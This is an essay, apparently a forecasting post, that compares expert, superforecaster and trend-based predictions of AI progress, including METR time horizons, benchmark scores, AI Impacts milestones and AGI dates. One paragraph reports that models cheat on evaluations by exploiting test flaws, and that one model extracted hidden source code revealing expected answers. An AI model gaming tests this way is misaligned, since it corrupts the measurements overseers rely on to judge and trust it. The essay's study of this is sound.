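
### Eight-hour tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest task length measured at that success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

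Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings. That would happen in September 2026 if the doubling time is three months, or in February 2027 if it is seven months, METR's original estimate. Many panelists may have answered before they could see the new 3.1-hour reading, so it is fairer to start from 1.5 hours, which requires 2.4 doublings. The trend would then reach eight hours between late November 2026 and September 2027, still earlier than the superforecasters' forecast of 2028.

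METR's newest figure is a time horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but Faisal doesn't give the success rate. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least five times its 80% horizon. If Astra's 40 hours is for 50% success and the ratio is similar, its 80% horizon is a little under eight hours. If the 40 hours is for 80% success, Astra passed the mark easily. The trend forecast was therefore much more accurate than either panel's. The superforecasters' forecast looks at least a year too late, and the experts' at least three years.

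Readings this high are unreliable, partly because models cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Such problems could move the date by months. But at the recent pace, three years is about ten doublings, so the readings would have to be roughly a thousand times too high for the experts to be right.

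The panel also forecast what the longest 80% horizon would be by the end of 2026. Together, the two answers imply how fast each group expected the horizon to grow before and after that date. The last column is calculated to the middle of the year each group named.

| Group | End of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Eight hours | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
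| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

For the rest of 2026, the experts and superforecasters forecast almost exactly METR's original trend, which is slower than its more recent one. They then expected growth to slow sharply. The later doubling times are rough because the two medians may belong to different people, but that can hardly explain the nearly fivefold slowdown in the experts' forecasts.

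### Scores on programming, mathematics and reading

LEAP's panel made a similar mistake in a round that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

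A reader objected in a comment on the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved only one, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast of 14% therefore amounted to about two problems, three fewer than the five GPT-5.2 solved.

Luck could explain part of this. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, and the chance is higher when many models take the test and only the best score counts. The forecast was still wrong, because it was a forecast of the best score. The small test mainly makes it hard to tell how much the experts underestimated the models' programming ability.

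Anyone who scores a new survey after a few months will also find mostly underestimates of AI progress, even if the panel is equally likely to err either way. This is because a forecast can be proved too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but it can't be proved too high until its date arrives.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament avoids this problem because its questions had fixed dates. Participants forecast the best AI scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). In September 2025 the institute reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on all three. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on these benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

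| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21% | 9% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7% |
| QuALITY score | 44% | 20% |
| Olympiad gold | 9% | 2% |

The experts were also surprised, but less so. The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so a forecaster who didn't foresee those advances would have been wrong about all four.

In an earlier contest, forecasters underestimated one kind of AI progress and slightly overestimated another. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI test scores for June 2022. They expected 13% on MATH, but the best model reached 50%. On a test of whether image classifiers can still recognize pictures altered to fool them, the best system reached 67%, slightly below the 70% they expected.

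### The AI Impacts milestones

AI Impacts' 2016 survey is now old enough for a longer test. Its respondents gave dates for specific tasks as well as for HLMI.

| Task | Year with a 50% chance, as of 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | No robot did so by then |
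| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so in 2022–23 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 |

The researchers' forecasts were a few years too late for programs and essays, 25 years too late for mathematics, and too early for laundry. They seem to have learned from these errors. Grace and colleagues found that by 2023, respondents expected the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later than they had in 2016, and the automation of AI researchers earlier.

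Respondents to the 2023 survey gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and at least one of these forecasts was too cautious. They gave even odds that AI could fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028, but Anthropic's agents were doing this in their safety experiments by mid-2026.

These forecasts are easier to prove too late than too early. AI Impacts calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build an AI that does it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chooses to. One success is enough to show that a task is feasible, but years without one may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. A defender of the laundry forecast could make that argument about 2022. The researchers may therefore have overestimated progress more often than the record clearly shows.

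### Trend forecasts that missed

Trend forecasters have been wrong too. In January 2026, Cotra used METR's trend to forecast a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of a higher figure. GPT-6 Astra reached the top of that range with more than three months left in the year. Cotra had already raised her estimate to over 100 hours in March. That may be slightly too high, because the horizon will be about 80 hours at the end of December if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

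A trend forecast can go out of date in months. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, measured the length of tasks AI can do without writing out intermediate reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes this way. The figure is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but even the lowest plausible value, eight minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

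Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt had found "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes that month, and no model passed eight hours until Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the steepest line in *AI 2027*'s graph implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and Mythos Preview had reached only 3.1 hours in May 2026.

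Both of these fast scenarios were about six months too early, while LEAP's experts look three or more years too late. However, the comparison favors the trend forecasters because they were mostly forecasting less than a year ahead, and such forecasts can't be three years too late.

### Human-level AI in 15 to 25 years

By contrast, many forecasts of human-level AI have already failed. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. Hinton's forecast about radiologists also gave too early a date.

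Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts and amateurs gave similar answers, and recent predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed. An arrival date 20 years away is soon enough to interest people, but few will remember to check it. AI Impacts later reported an error in the calculations, so the similarity between experts and amateurs is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

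Respondents to the 2023 survey expected HLMI in 24 years, and the LEAP experts also expect AGI in 24 years. But in AI Impacts' surveys the expected wait nearly halved between 2016 and 2023, so AI researchers were not simply repeating that human-level AI is about 20 years off. Their forecasts could still be wrong.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores a few years ahead and been too early in predicting when AI would match people at everything. These errors are compatible, because forecasters may have underestimated both how quickly AI would master well-defined tasks and how much of human work consists of something else.

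### Why panels and trends disagree

Panelists tend to base their forecasts on what AI can do now. On the programming test, the best models had each solved one problem in 15, and the median expert expected two in 15 a year later. Such a forecast is too cautious when scores can jump from almost nothing to a third in one release instead of rising in small steps.

They also allow for obstacles that they can't name. Suppose a panelist thinks that if the trend holds, AI will reach some level between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029, with every month equally likely. Her median date is then the middle of 2028. If she also sees a 40% chance that something stops the trend for a decade, only 60% of the probability is spread over those three years. The total reaches 50% five-sixths of the way through them, so her median moves to the middle of 2029. That is a year later than if she had simply extended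 the trend, even though she thinks the trend will probably hold.

In LEAP's late 2025 round, some panelists did name an obstacle, writing that a bubble was behind the high valuations of AI companies and the rapid construction of data centres. If investors stop paying, growth in computing power will slow, and people can't foresee that slowdown by extrapolating from past data.

AI Impacts' 2023 respondents gave both kinds of forecast, so the two can be compared within one group. Their estimates of past progress implied human-level AI in 19 years, while their direct answers about HLMI implied 24. The gap would be wider if the first figure allowed for acceleration, because 60% of them said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said it had been slower. Some of the gap must come from the last few tasks, since HLMI requires AI to do all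 of them. The rest looks like an allowance for setbacks.

This allowance is sensible for a date decades away, but it was too large for the eight-hour horizon because very little can go wrong in 1.4 doublings.

Trend forecasters make the opposite mistake if they assume that measured tasks represent all work. Naam compared METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real tasks there. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, he estimates that METR's method would have given an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon at Google, about nine minutes.

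Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure himself, and it may be too high. If Astra's 80% horizon is just under eight hours, the gaps are about 40-fold and 50-fold. At the recent pace, AI would close even a 50-fold gap in under two years if both horizons grew equally fast. Naam says they don't, and that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would suggest. If that continues, the delay will lengthen every year. But five months is a short period to judge from, and some of the tasks employees gave to AI may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum.

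Other evidence points to a large gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### From missed benchmarks to AGI dates

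If people underestimated benchmark scores because they misjudged the general speed of AI progress, all their dates would be too late, including those for AGI. But underestimating the scores doesn't imply that their AGI dates are too late if they misjudged only how well a benchmark reflects real work.

An expert might expect AGI in 2050 because she thinks AI's score on some benchmark has to double 12 times, at two years per doubling. If the score then starts to double every year and 12 doublings are still enough, she should move her date to 2038. But she may also see that AI with twice the score is much less useful at work than she had assumed, and that AGI will take 24 doublings. That brings the date back to 2050, so she has no reason to change her forecast even though she was badly wrong about the benchmark.

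Reality is probably between these two cases. Anthropic's and OpenAI's records of their own research show that AI has become much more useful as well as better at tests, so some of the extra speed is real. But if Hong and Naam are right about real work, AI is also further from AGI than the scores suggest. Forecasters who underestimated progress on the benchmarks should usually move their AGI dates earlier, but by less than a direct calculation from the scores would imply.

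The forecasting panels' results slightly support the inference. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were less surprised by the benchmark results than the superforecasters were, and they also expected advanced AI 14 years earlier. In LEAP's 2026 round, the superforecasters were more accurate on the eight-hour horizon and gave the earlier date for AGI. People who expect fast progress on one question seem to expect it on others, which makes it more likely that a single belief about speed lies behind both answers. This does not show that the earlier AGI date is right, because someone who expects everything to happen quickly will look accurate on every question where progress was fast.

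LEAP's errors about programming are fairly good evidence that its panel's forecasts for automated AI research will also prove too slow, because AI research consists largely of programming and experiments with measurable results. The errors are weaker evidence about the panel's forecasts for AGI, which LEAP defines as AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

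### Why past accuracy can't test the explosion

Someone heating a pan of water on a steady flame can accurately predict its temperature minute by minute until it reaches 100°C, when the water boils and stops getting hotter. Correct predictions at 60°C and 80°C would not reveal this, because the change depends on how water behaves, not on past accuracy.

The same is true of trends in AI. METR first based its trend on data from a time when people did nearly all AI research. The trend's success shows that progress was steady under those conditions, but not what happens when AI does the research. It therefore doesn't support the view that the old rate will continue or the view that an explosion will occur. Those who expect an explosion need evidence about returns to research effort.

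Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps the two questions apart in his response to METR's study of Anthropic. He made a large change to his estimate of when AI will fully automate AI research, because AI was already better at it than he had realised and was improving faster. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then accelerate until AI reached superintelligence. For that, he considers each link in the feedback loop:

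- **From better AI to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour, so he thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- **From more labour to more research.** Labour has already helped to double the pace without a shortage of chips stopping it. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but chips could still run short later.
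- **From more research to better AI.** Some of the recent speed-up came from progress simply getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. He takes this as evidence of somewhat higher returns to research.

The last of these inferences is the weakest, because a new method may give a burst of easy progress and then run out, so the burst would be weak evidence of returns in later years. His point about chips is stronger, but it covers only a twofold speed-up, and an explosion would need the same link to hold at ten or a hundred times the old pace.

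Extrapolating the acceleration instead of the trend doesn't solve the problem, because a single change of pace fits different forecasts equally well. If the pace has nearly doubled in a year, one forecaster can assume that it stays at the new rate, and another that it doubles again. Cotra notes that if the speed-up METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

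Even a sudden break in METR's trend would be ambiguous. Cotra suggests that a software project of several months may consist mostly of tasks that take a few weeks each. Once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, other agents could divide a big project among them. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because somebody still has to understand the whole project. If it did work, the time horizon would rise sharply even if AI research had not sped up.

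A better test is a forecast about the pace of AI progress itself, such as the question in METR's 2025 pilot survey of whether the pace would triple before 2029. If it doesn't, that can't be confirmed until the end of 2028.
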